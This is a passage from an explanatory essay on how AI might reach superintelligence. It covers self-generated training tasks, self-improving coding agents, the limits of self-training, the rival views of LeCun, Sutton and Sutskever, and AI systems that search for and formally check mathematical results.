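Robots also learn more slowly than programs because they can't practise faster than real time. XDOF's six workstations can run 480 trials a day. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers during its training, and the six workstations would need 30 years to make that many attempts. A thousand workstations could do it in about 66 days, so a developer can speed up learning on short tasks by buying more of them. When an action takes a year to show its effect, more robots allow more experiments at once, but each round of learning still takes a year.

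## Systems that set their own tasks

A fixed set of training problems becomes less useful as a model improves, however fast it practises, because it learns nothing from problems it always solves. People can write harder problems, but this gets slower and more expensive as models approach the writers' ability. In open-ended learning, the system produces new tasks itself.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave the idea a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as game strategies, proofs or aircraft designs, and an observer tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

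- It is novel if, for any $t$ and any later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. Given what the observer knows now, something harder to predict is always still to come.
- It is learnable if $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t < t' < T$. Seeing more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. The observer soon learns that every pixel is random, and after that no picture is harder to predict than the one before. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels stays surprising, but it isn't learnable, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next. A program that teaches itself noughts and crosses meets both conditions for a while. Eventually it plays perfectly and anyone who has followed its progress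 can predict its moves, so it no longer meets the novelty condition.

Go is also finite, but people can't exhaust it. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that beat even players who had studied its earlier ones. They count DeepMind's Adaptive Agent as open-ended for only about a month of training, after which it produced less and less that was new.

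Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Aircraft designs that are novel and learnable for an engineering student would mean nothing to a mouse and might already be familiar to a superintelligent alien. A system could also become so advanced that people no longer learned from its output. It would then stop being open-ended for them, even if it was still improving.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superintelligence must be open-ended. Human societies build up knowledge through open-ended invention, so a system that no human can match must be able to do this too. A fixed dataset is unlikely to teach this, since books and papers rarely record the full process that led to a discovery. The researchers think the fastest route is for a model to propose hypotheses, test them and learn from the results.

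The first step is convincing, at least if superintelligence means outperforming a large research field for a decade. But it concerns what the finished system can do, and developers might build such a system without open-ended training. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in 2026, although no training text could have contained the answer. Hughes and colleagues accept that some fixed dataset would be enough in principle, and claim only that nobody is likely to collect it efficiently in advance. They also expected the gains from scaling on passively collected data to level off soon, but pretraining losses fell unusually fast in 2026. Open-ended training seems useful for getting tasks when people can't supply them, but not proven to be necessary.

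### From obstacle courses to chosen goals

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), an early system of this kind by Wang, Lehman and colleagues, generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and paired each course with its own walker. It trained the walkers, created new courses by making small changes to existing ones, and periodically moved walkers between courses.

The transfers were important because agents could learn skills on one course that they needed for another. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET's agents eventually solved courses they could not have learned by training on them directly. But the program could vary the terrain only in certain ways, so it would run out of challenges once its agents could handle every possible course. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, adds that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

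Small random changes to tasks work less well in a richer world, where most new tasks are pointless. In Minecraft, a generator could produce tasks such as stacking 37 dirt blocks, then 38, then 39. Nobody has a formula for which tasks are interesting, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about what interests people. The OMNI system uses a language model to pick interesting tasks. Voyager uses one to propose the next Minecraft task and write a program to carry it out, then stores the programs that work in a library for reuse.

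Even with better proposals, tasks can become too long to learn. In *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) point out that complex goals combine many actions, and that progress stalls when each new goal takes longer to master than the last. An agent with ten possible actions has a million sequences to consider for a six-step goal. If it has already learned each half of the goal as a single skill, it has 12 options (the ten actions and the two skills) and needs only two choices, which leaves 144 sequences. HERAKLES turns mastered goals into such skills, but it assumes that the goals and their rewards are already given.

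### A proposer and a solver in one model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write its own problems and train on them. Every problem uses a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might square a number and add up the digits of the result, so that 12 gives 144 and then 9. The model can be asked for any of the three parts:

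- Given the program and the input 12, what is the output?
- Given the program and the output 9, what input would produce it? Both 12 and 3 are correct.
- Given some inputs and outputs, what is the program?

One round of the first type of problem goes as follows:

1. As proposer, the model sees a few earlier problems and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give two different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer.
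3. As solver, the same model attempts the problem several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeded or always failed.
5. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones.
6. Training adjusts the model's parameters for both roles, and the valid problem joins the store of examples.

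The proposer's reward appears to favour problems that are almost impossible. But with $n$ attempts, a problem that the solver gets right with probability $p$ earns an average reward of

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

because an almost impossible problem usually produces no successes at all. With eight attempts, the average is 0.07 at $p$ = 1 percent, 0.65 at 26 percent and 0.10 at 90 percent. The proposer therefore does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, the same problem earns less, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

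Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had selected. Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On problems like those in training, the smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps.

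"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training, since the models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The gain from self-play also depends on the starting model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points from self-play, compared with 4.5 from training on human-selected problems.

### Real software and solved problems

The Python interpreter can check a program, but it contains little of what a programmer knows. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that a person who learned from the interpreter alone could master the language but would never discover how real projects are organised.

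The SSR system plays against itself in real codebases. The model first breaks a working program and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. It then has to repair the program, with the missing tests as its only description of what went wrong. Automatic checks confirm that tests which used to pass now fail, and that every file the model changed contributes to the bug. When a repair fails, the resulting code becomes a new, more complex bug.

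SSR raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and by 7.8 points on a harder set. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a version trained in the same codebases on human-written issues and tests. Training only on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play worked less well, which is direct evidence that continuing to generate new tasks helps.

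The instructions for creating bugs mattered more than the reward for difficulty. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Training worked much better when they told the model to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes, so it still relied on people to work out what a good task looked like. Rewarding it for bugs of suitable difficulty, with a formula adapted from Absolute Zero, made almost no difference.

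For business and planning tasks, there is usually no set of tests. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, get around this by starting from the solution. Their system picks a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order each week, and solves it. A language model then builds a scenario around the problem, with at least ten tools and with the important numbers hidden. The agent has to discover those numbers and act on them. Its score is

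$$\frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0}$$

limited to between 0 and 1, where $u$ is the agent's result, $u_0$ is the result of a simple default strategy and $u^*$ is the best possible result. If the default earns $200 and the optimum is $1,000, an agent that earns $600 scores 0.5.

The system made 3,300 environments for one to three cents each. Training on them raised a small Qwen model's average score on five types of problem from 0.204 to 0.815. The model also got better at running a simulated online shop for a year, a task it had not trained on. Its average final balance over five runs rose from about 54,000 to 183,000, compared with 165,000 for the larger Qwen3.7-Max.

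The original model could already solve the mathematics. It scored 0.962 when the same problems were written out in full, but only 0.231 when it had to act on them step by step, even with all the numbers revealed. Training raised the second score to 0.875. The training mostly taught the model to use knowledge it already had. For example, the model learned to plan for all seven periods of a budget instead of spending nearly everything in the first three.

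A frozen copy of the model could also build environments that the model itself initially failed in, because the copy had access to the solutions. On the largest version of one problem, the model scored 0.085 before training and 0.946 after. This removes the worry that a model can't write problems beyond its own level. But people still choose the types of problem and supply the solvers, so the number of new kinds of task remains finite.

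### An agent that rewrites its own code

A system can also try to improve its own code. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, would rewrite any part of its code once it had proved that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model plus the code that directs its work and gives it tools. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent studies its test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

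The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files. They had also started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best, so part of the gain came from using more computation on each task.

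Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes and progress soon slowed, so the improved agents were better at improving agents. In the other, the system kept only its latest version, and one bad change made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents, so a system that always kept the top scorer would have discarded them.

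The changes worked on more than one model and benchmark. They raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. A single run took about two weeks. The language model's parameters, the benchmarks and the rules for running the archive stayed fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore improved its agent's tools and working methods, while the underlying intelligence still came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

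The step that turned test results into instructions for the next change was also fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made it editable in *Hyperagents*. Their system improved at coding about as much as its predecessor, and it also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The methods it developed for improving itself on those last two tasks, such as keeping a record of past performance, then helped it build better agents for grading mathematics. *Hyperagents* still used frozen models and fixed tests, and it does not present the results as evidence of unbounded or accelerating improvement.

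*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no general procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every false one. A system that uses tests instead of proofs can reliably find changes that raise its test score, provided the set of tests and candidate changes is limited, but a series of such changes can still lower its true performance.

### The era of experience

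David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Rich Sutton make a broader case for this kind of learning in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that it can't contain discoveries people haven't made. They propose that agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions, which they say will provide more and better data as the agents improve.

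Such agents would learn continuously over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. They would act in the digital or physical world, plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and get their rewards from those effects. An agent asked to improve someone's fitness might be rewarded based on the person's heart rate, sleep and steps. One of the essay's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more.

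Absolute Zero, SSR and the simulated shops support part of this argument, since models in all three improved through interaction without new human examples. But their rewards came from Python, software tests and solved equations. Heart rate is a much less reliable measure of fitness, since some drugs lower it without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest using user feedback to adjust which measurements count. That might work, but it brings back some dependence on human judgement.

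Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that Silver and Sutton's essay leaves too little for people to do. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene. Weston and Foerster think that AI built to do research with people would reach superintelligence faster and more safely. Their claim about safety is easier to accept than their claim about speed, because they offer no experiment comparing the speed of the two approaches.

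### Loops that level off

Many self-training loops improve for a few rounds and then stop or get worse. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers for five rounds, using two standard methods. The model's accuracy on medical questions rose and then fell. A likely cause is that easy problems produce most of the correct answers. If a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, it collects 90 solutions to the easy one for each solution to the hard one. A method that collected more hard examples kept improving the model, but by less each round.

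Other studies found similar limits:

- *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a rise followed by a collapse, and found that simply chaining rounds of self-training was fragile in a 3-billion-parameter model.
- *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) repeatedly trained models on text they had written themselves and found no improvement at any size. It suggests that successful loops owe their gains to the people who designed them.
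- *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on logic puzzles without answer keys. A 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8 to 8.4 percent, while a 4-billion-parameter one improved by 31 percent relative to its starting score.

The last result suggests that a model has to be fairly good at a task before its own feedback is more helpful than misleading. All these studies used small models, and Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size, so the studies are weak evidence about how far such a loop could improve a frontier developer's models.

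A loop can also keep producing new tasks that aren't worth learning. Absolute Zero rewards its proposer for a task's difficulty, with no term for usefulness. A program that multiplies two 15-digit numbers gives the solver a hard problem with a checkable answer, so it can earn the proposer as much reward as a problem that teaches a widely useful idea.

Cao and Yang propose judging a new concept by whether it shortens the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own definition. If 100 programs of 20 lines each can share a new 30-line function that cuts them to 12 lines, the total falls from 2,000 lines to 1,230. Ideally, the concept also makes some previously unsolvable problems solvable. An earlier system, DreamCoder, builds a library of reusable functions in roughly this way, but within a given programming language and set of tasks. Cao and Yang argue that today's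 models recombine concepts inherited from human data. The proposed measure works only if someone knows which problems matter, so judging really new ideas remains difficult.

### Reaching beyond the starting model

A more general objection holds that training after pretraining can't produce an ability that pretraining never provided, a view that *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states without qualification. The mathematical version concerns a model's support, the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. If a model starts with probability $p_0(y)$ of giving answer $y$, ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model changes this to

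$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer, 0 for all others and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 22,000. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance rises to about 2 percent, and a second round takes it to 99.8 percent. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, however many rounds follow.

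*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) explains that this happens because the model never produces the answer, so there is nothing to reward. It adds that such an answer is out of reach only for a given model, budget and training process. New data or a different architecture could change that.

The formula is correct, but real systems may not meet its assumptions, one of which is that the probability is exactly zero. Language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability, and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) notes that researchers generally can't verify zero support in a real model. In practice, then, the obstacle is that good answers are too rare to find. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recommends asking separately how often a model produces complete solutions and whether it has the basic steps. If a solution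 combines two steps that each succeed once in 10,000 attempts, the model will find it once in 100 million. If easier tasks first raise each step to 50 percent, it will find the solution a quarter of the time. A good sequence of self-set tasks could achieve this, although *Primitives and Paths* also found that mastering the steps is not always enough.

The formula also treats each answer separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one answer can change the probability of others that the model has never produced. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) showed that small networks can sometimes learn a logical rule that they could not have learned by blending their training examples. The networks had two layers and the tasks were artificial, so the result shows only that such learning is possible.

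Finally, the argument assumes that the system receives nothing useful from outside. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a related impossibility result for language models that train on their own output. The result does not apply if outside information keeps coming in. Absolute Zero gets that information from Python, and SSR gets it from real codebases. Tools can also let a model do more, even if the model is frozen. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script to run tests in isolation, then uses it to check repairs it could not check before. The paper still predicts an eventual ceiling if the model never changes.

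A model can repeatedly fail a problem that it is able to solve, so it is easy to mistake a later lucky success for a new ability. When *Phantom Gains* (2026) counted a single success as proof of new ability, a model that had received no further training appeared to have gained the ability to solve 28 percent of the problems it had previously failed.

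## The case that a different kind of system is needed

Most of the recent systems described so far start from a large language model and add search, feedback or practice. Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, who all helped develop the methods behind today's AI, doubt that this approach will lead to superintelligence. They disagree about what is missing. LeCun thinks it is a model of the physical world, Sutton thinks it is learning from the consequences of one's own actions, and Sutskever thinks it is the ability to generalise from limited experience.

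### LeCun and abstract prediction

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports him saying at an October 2026 event in Seoul that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is far harder to predict. His evidence was that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that does new tasks without training. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him in July calling language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video.

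His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree. A model that predicts every pixel has to predict how each leaf will move, which is impossible. If the leaves contribute 10,000 units of unavoidable error and misplacing the ball adds 50, learning where the ball goes reduces the total error by only about half a percent.

JEPA predicts a summary instead. An encoder $f$ turns the current clip $x$ and the next clip $y$ into short lists of numbers. A predictor $g$ then estimates the second list from the first and, in versions built for planning, from the action $a$ taken in between. Training reduces

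$$\lVert g(f(x),a) - f(y) \rVert^2$$

Training also adjusts the encoder, so it can learn to omit the leaves. But the encoder could also reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every clip the same list, so developers have to add something that keeps the lists informative. To act, a robot can encode a picture of its goal, try out sequences of actions in the predictor, and choose the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the encoded goal.

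MuZero also planned with an internal state that left out irrelevant details, but it needed games with rewards to learn that state, while JEPA can learn from ordinary video. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says he wants to combine a model like JEPA with lasting memory, reasoning and planning at several levels of detail.

The results so far are modest. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command, the news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from LeCun's circle that support JEPA's training target but show that current models remain brittle.

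The driving example is weaker support for JEPA than it seems. Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles. A learner who practises for 50 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 1,500, so Waymo has had over 130,000 times as much practice. But Waymo's driving system isn't a language model, so the gap is a problem for machine learning in general, and nobody has shown that JEPA closes it. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in 41 percent of trials on real robot tasks, which is evidence against the claim that language models are useless with real signals.

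A language model might also learn a world model just by predicting text. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later study, models gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York City, but their internal maps contained impossible routes. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee an accurate world model. One way to test a model's map is to close a few streets, since a driver with an accurate map can work out a detour.

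LeCun's case would be much stronger if a robot controlled by JEPA learned new household tasks from a few hours of practice and a language model given the same robot and practice could not. It would be weaker if language models' control of robots kept improving at its 2026 pace, or if JEPA turned out to need as much data as language models do.

### Sutton and learning from consequences

In a September 2025 interview, Sutton objected to imitation, arguing that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen. Predicting the next word is not a goal in the outside world, so the model gets no feedback from later events on whether its output was a good choice. He proposes instead the kind of continually learning agent described in the essay on the era of experience.

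Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already gives language models goals and consequences for their outputs. Sutton's objection still partly applies, because most of a model's knowledge comes from human text and its learning normally ends before release.

David Silver, Sutton's former student, is testing the purest form of the idea, in which systems learn from experience without imitating human data at all. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 to build such systems but has no product yet. The best evidence for this approach is still AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed a network trained on human games.

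Go made it unusually easy to learn from scratch. Even two random players produce a winner, so the system had something to learn from in its first game. But a model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in $10^{100}$ of writing a particular 20-token program. Without pretraining on human text, it would need a long series of easier tasks first.

Vindicating Sutton would require a system that masters several unrelated fields without human examples and at an affordable cost. His case would also be stronger if agents that started from human text levelled off while agents without it kept improving, and results from games suggest this is possible. If language-model agents instead learn continuously from their own work without levelling off, imitation will look like a useful start rather than a dead end.

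### Sutskever and generalisation

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said the most fundamental problem is that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". Although models do very well on difficult programming tests, he described a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first.

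Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Models resemble the first student, since developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

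One reply is that people seem to learn quickly only because evolution prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, and notes that a five-year-old can recognise cars well enough to drive. But our ancestors didn't do mathematics or write programs, and people still learn to do both with relatively little practice. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning, which a machine could in principle share. This doesn't quite follow, because evolution could have provided abilities, such as handling language and tracking objects, that happen to help with mathematics too.

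Sutskever has not said what the better method is. He expects some benefit from value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going, but thinks they would only speed up learning that is possible without them. He pictures superintelligence as a very fast learner, like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first. Copies of it could learn different jobs and pool what they learned, which people can't do.

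Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Events since then partly support this view. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, so research did matter more than size. But those algorithms improved language models rather than replacing them, and pretraining sped up, although Sutskever had expected it to run short of data.

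Outsiders can't judge SSI's approach. The company had published no research by August 2026, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* quotes Sutskever saying that SSI studies "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". In July he announced that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and would increase its computing power tenfold, in a statement published by NVIDIA (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first model might be close. An investor's willingness to pay for the computers is some evidence that the approach is promising, but it doesn't show that the approach works.

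Generalisation is easier to test than most of these claims. Researchers could invent a skill after a model's training ended, give people and the model the same short course in it, and test both on related problems that the course didn't cover. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it needed about half as many actions as the median person, are evidence against Sutskever's view. They would be weaker evidence if developers had trained the model on many similar puzzles, which is how the first student would have prepared.

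### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe another possible limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world, proposing ideas and testing them, whereas language models get these concepts ready-made from text. The models are very good at recombining existing concepts, but they may not be able to form new basic ones from raw observations. If so, their rapid progress on benchmarks shows that they are mastering what people already know how to describe and check, and that progress may slow beyond that point.

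Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper, defends a stronger version, that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to physical reality. It is hard to see what result would refute this, since its defenders could say of any apparent discovery that the concept wasn't new or that people had supplied the connection. The weaker version, that training on human text doesn't teach concept formation, is easier to test.

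Even then, people have to agree on what counts as a new concept. Unreasonable Labs, a company that combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning, asked its system for a printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The system proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a similar design when two journalists at Transformer gave it the same problem, and scientists had been publishing such designs for decades. It is also hard to judge whether the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 involve new concepts, because people had already stated most of the questions, and a surprising proof may still be built from familiar concepts.

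### Models that know only the past

Training a model only on old texts would help with this, because we know which concepts came later. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

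That is probably right, but no person could have done it either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries, many scientists and many experiments. A fairer test would be to give the model astronomers' measurements of the planets and ask for a law that explains them.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test with a much smaller gap. Developers would train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. The missing idea was that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

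The answer would be easy to check. Einstein's own 1911 calculation of how much the Sun bends starlight gave only about half the correct value, so a model that found the full value and explained Mercury's orbit would have gone beyond the physics of its time. Supporters of the abstraction barrier could still reply that the model had combined existing mathematics with existing physics. Passing the test would be strong evidence that recombination can produce a scientific revolution, but weaker evidence that models can form concepts from raw data.

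A failure would be harder to interpret because there is so little old text. Small models of this kind already exist. One version of Ranke-4B, for example, has four billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens of text from 1913 or earlier. That takes about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, some 50,000 times fewer than $10^{26}$. A model this small might fail simply because it is bad at physics. To check, one could train a second model of the same size on modern text without relativity and see whether it could solve other hard physics problems.

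The test also has to keep out hindsight. A modern introduction to an old book could reveal the answer, and so could asking the model whether gravity might be a kind of geometry. If the model writes a million theories and a physicist picks out Einstein's, the physicist has done part of the work. The model itself would have to choose the best of its theories, using only the evidence available in 1911.

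### Three replies

Critics of language models have been wrong about specific limits. In a 2022 podcast, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. The low early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also soon out of date. These cases are good reason to distrust claims that a model can never do a particular thing. They are weaker evidence against broader predictions, and LeCun's point about household robots has held up better so far.

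The second reply is that developers can add whatever is missing. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach won't reach human-level AGI on its own. But they distinguish a paradigm shift, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure, from an evolution of the current paradigm, such as longer memory, continual learning or more training in interactive environments. Known weaknesses, such as making up facts, have lessened with each generation of models without a paradigm shift.

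This makes the dispute partly about definitions. If a pretrained network with lasting memory, a learned model of physics and continual reinforcement learning became superintelligent, both sides could claim to have been right. A useful prediction has to specify in advance which component developers will need to replace. There would be evidence for a shift if a weakness persisted through several generations of models despite serious efforts to fix it, and a differently built system then overcame it at small scale.

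Finally, many fast copies of a human-level system might be enough even if no single copy ever passed that level. This is a strong reply to the claim that models learn inefficiently, since a slow learner needs to learn each job only once before developers copy it. It is a weaker reply to the abstraction barrier, since copies of a system that can't form a certain kind of concept can't form it either. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think a collective could go far beyond AGI despite the barrier. Their view would gain support if teams of agents developed useful concepts that single agents given the same total computation did not.

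### Why this route is so hard to forecast

The history of neural networks shows that someone can pick the winning approach and still be wrong by half a century about when it will succeed. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, and the *New York Times* predicted machines that would walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules. Neural networks took over only after 2012, when Sutskever and two colleagues won an image-recognition contest with a network called AlexNet.

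Past breakthroughs are also too few to give a reliable rate. If they arrive at random, at an average rate of $r$ per year, the chance of at least one within five years is $1 - e^{-5r}$. Counting AlexNet, the transformer architecture of 2017 and the reasoning models of 2024 as breakthroughs gives three in the 14 years to 2026, and a chance of 66 percent. Treating the last two as refinements of the first leaves one breakthrough, and a chance of 30 percent. Both figures include breakthroughs that would not lead to superintelligence.

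A different kind of system may arrive with little warning. Sutskever points out that AlexNet took two graphics chips to train and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, so people who track the largest computing clusters could miss the next such idea. Companies now also keep their best ideas secret, and Sutskever declined to discuss his.

A new method would also face limits. Oliver Cameron of Odyssey told Transformer that general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The most useful data for world models is first-person video of everyday tasks, which is so scarce that startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry while wearing cameras on their foreheads.

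Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 percent. That uncertainty should widen a forecast in both directions. If the ideas are necessary and nobody finds them, progress could stall even as computing power keeps growing. If someone finds one soon, progress could speed up because the computers to scale it up already exist.

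## Thousands of agents and machine-checked proofs in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence so far against the view that language models need replacing. In 2026, models combined with search and exact checking solved problems that had been open for decades, and in one case for more than a century. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) plots the famous problems on Wikipedia's list by the year they were solved. About three were solved each year from 2015 to 2025, with no stated use of AI. For 2026 Pagel counts 13, all solved with AI, including three not yet on the list.

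### Propose, check, repeat

An early system of this kind was DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), which searched for short programs that construct mathematical objects. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which the card game SET illustrates. The deck has 81 cards, and players look for three that form a "set". At most 20 cards can lie on the table without a set among them. Each card corresponds to a point in four dimensions with three possible values per coordinate ($3^4 = 81$), and mathematicians want to know the largest number of points with no set among them in higher dimensions.

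In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points. FunSearch repeated four steps:

1. A language model reads a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one, which gives every point a priority.
2. A fixed routine goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a set.
3. The number of points in the resulting collection is the program's score.
4. High-scoring programs go into a database, which supplies the examples for the next round.

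The largest known collection had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Most of the programs it tried were useless, but this did no harm because the routine can't build an invalid collection. A loop like this one can find better examples but can't prove that none exists, so the result doesn't rule out a collection of 513 points.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, applied the loop to whole programs of hundreds of lines. One of its results is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. When a program applies the new method repeatedly to the blocks of a large $n \times n$ matrix, the work grows as about $n^{2.79}$, compared with $n^{2.81}$ for Strassen's. Other methods already did better on very large matrices, and in November 2026 OpenAI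 proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4.

Proofs are harder to find this way because a proof with one false step may be worth nothing, whereas a collection of 500 points is visibly better than one of 490. DeepMind's AlphaProof gets feedback on each step by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Its network proposes the next step, and Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved. The system searches over steps much as AlphaZero searches over moves, and it trains on the proofs it completes. For a very hard problem, it also generates variants and trains on those before returning to the original. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the search took up to three days.

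### What Lean guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this checking with a small program called the kernel. However persuasively a step is written, the kernel accepts it only if it follows by a permitted rule from the axioms, definitions or previously accepted results.

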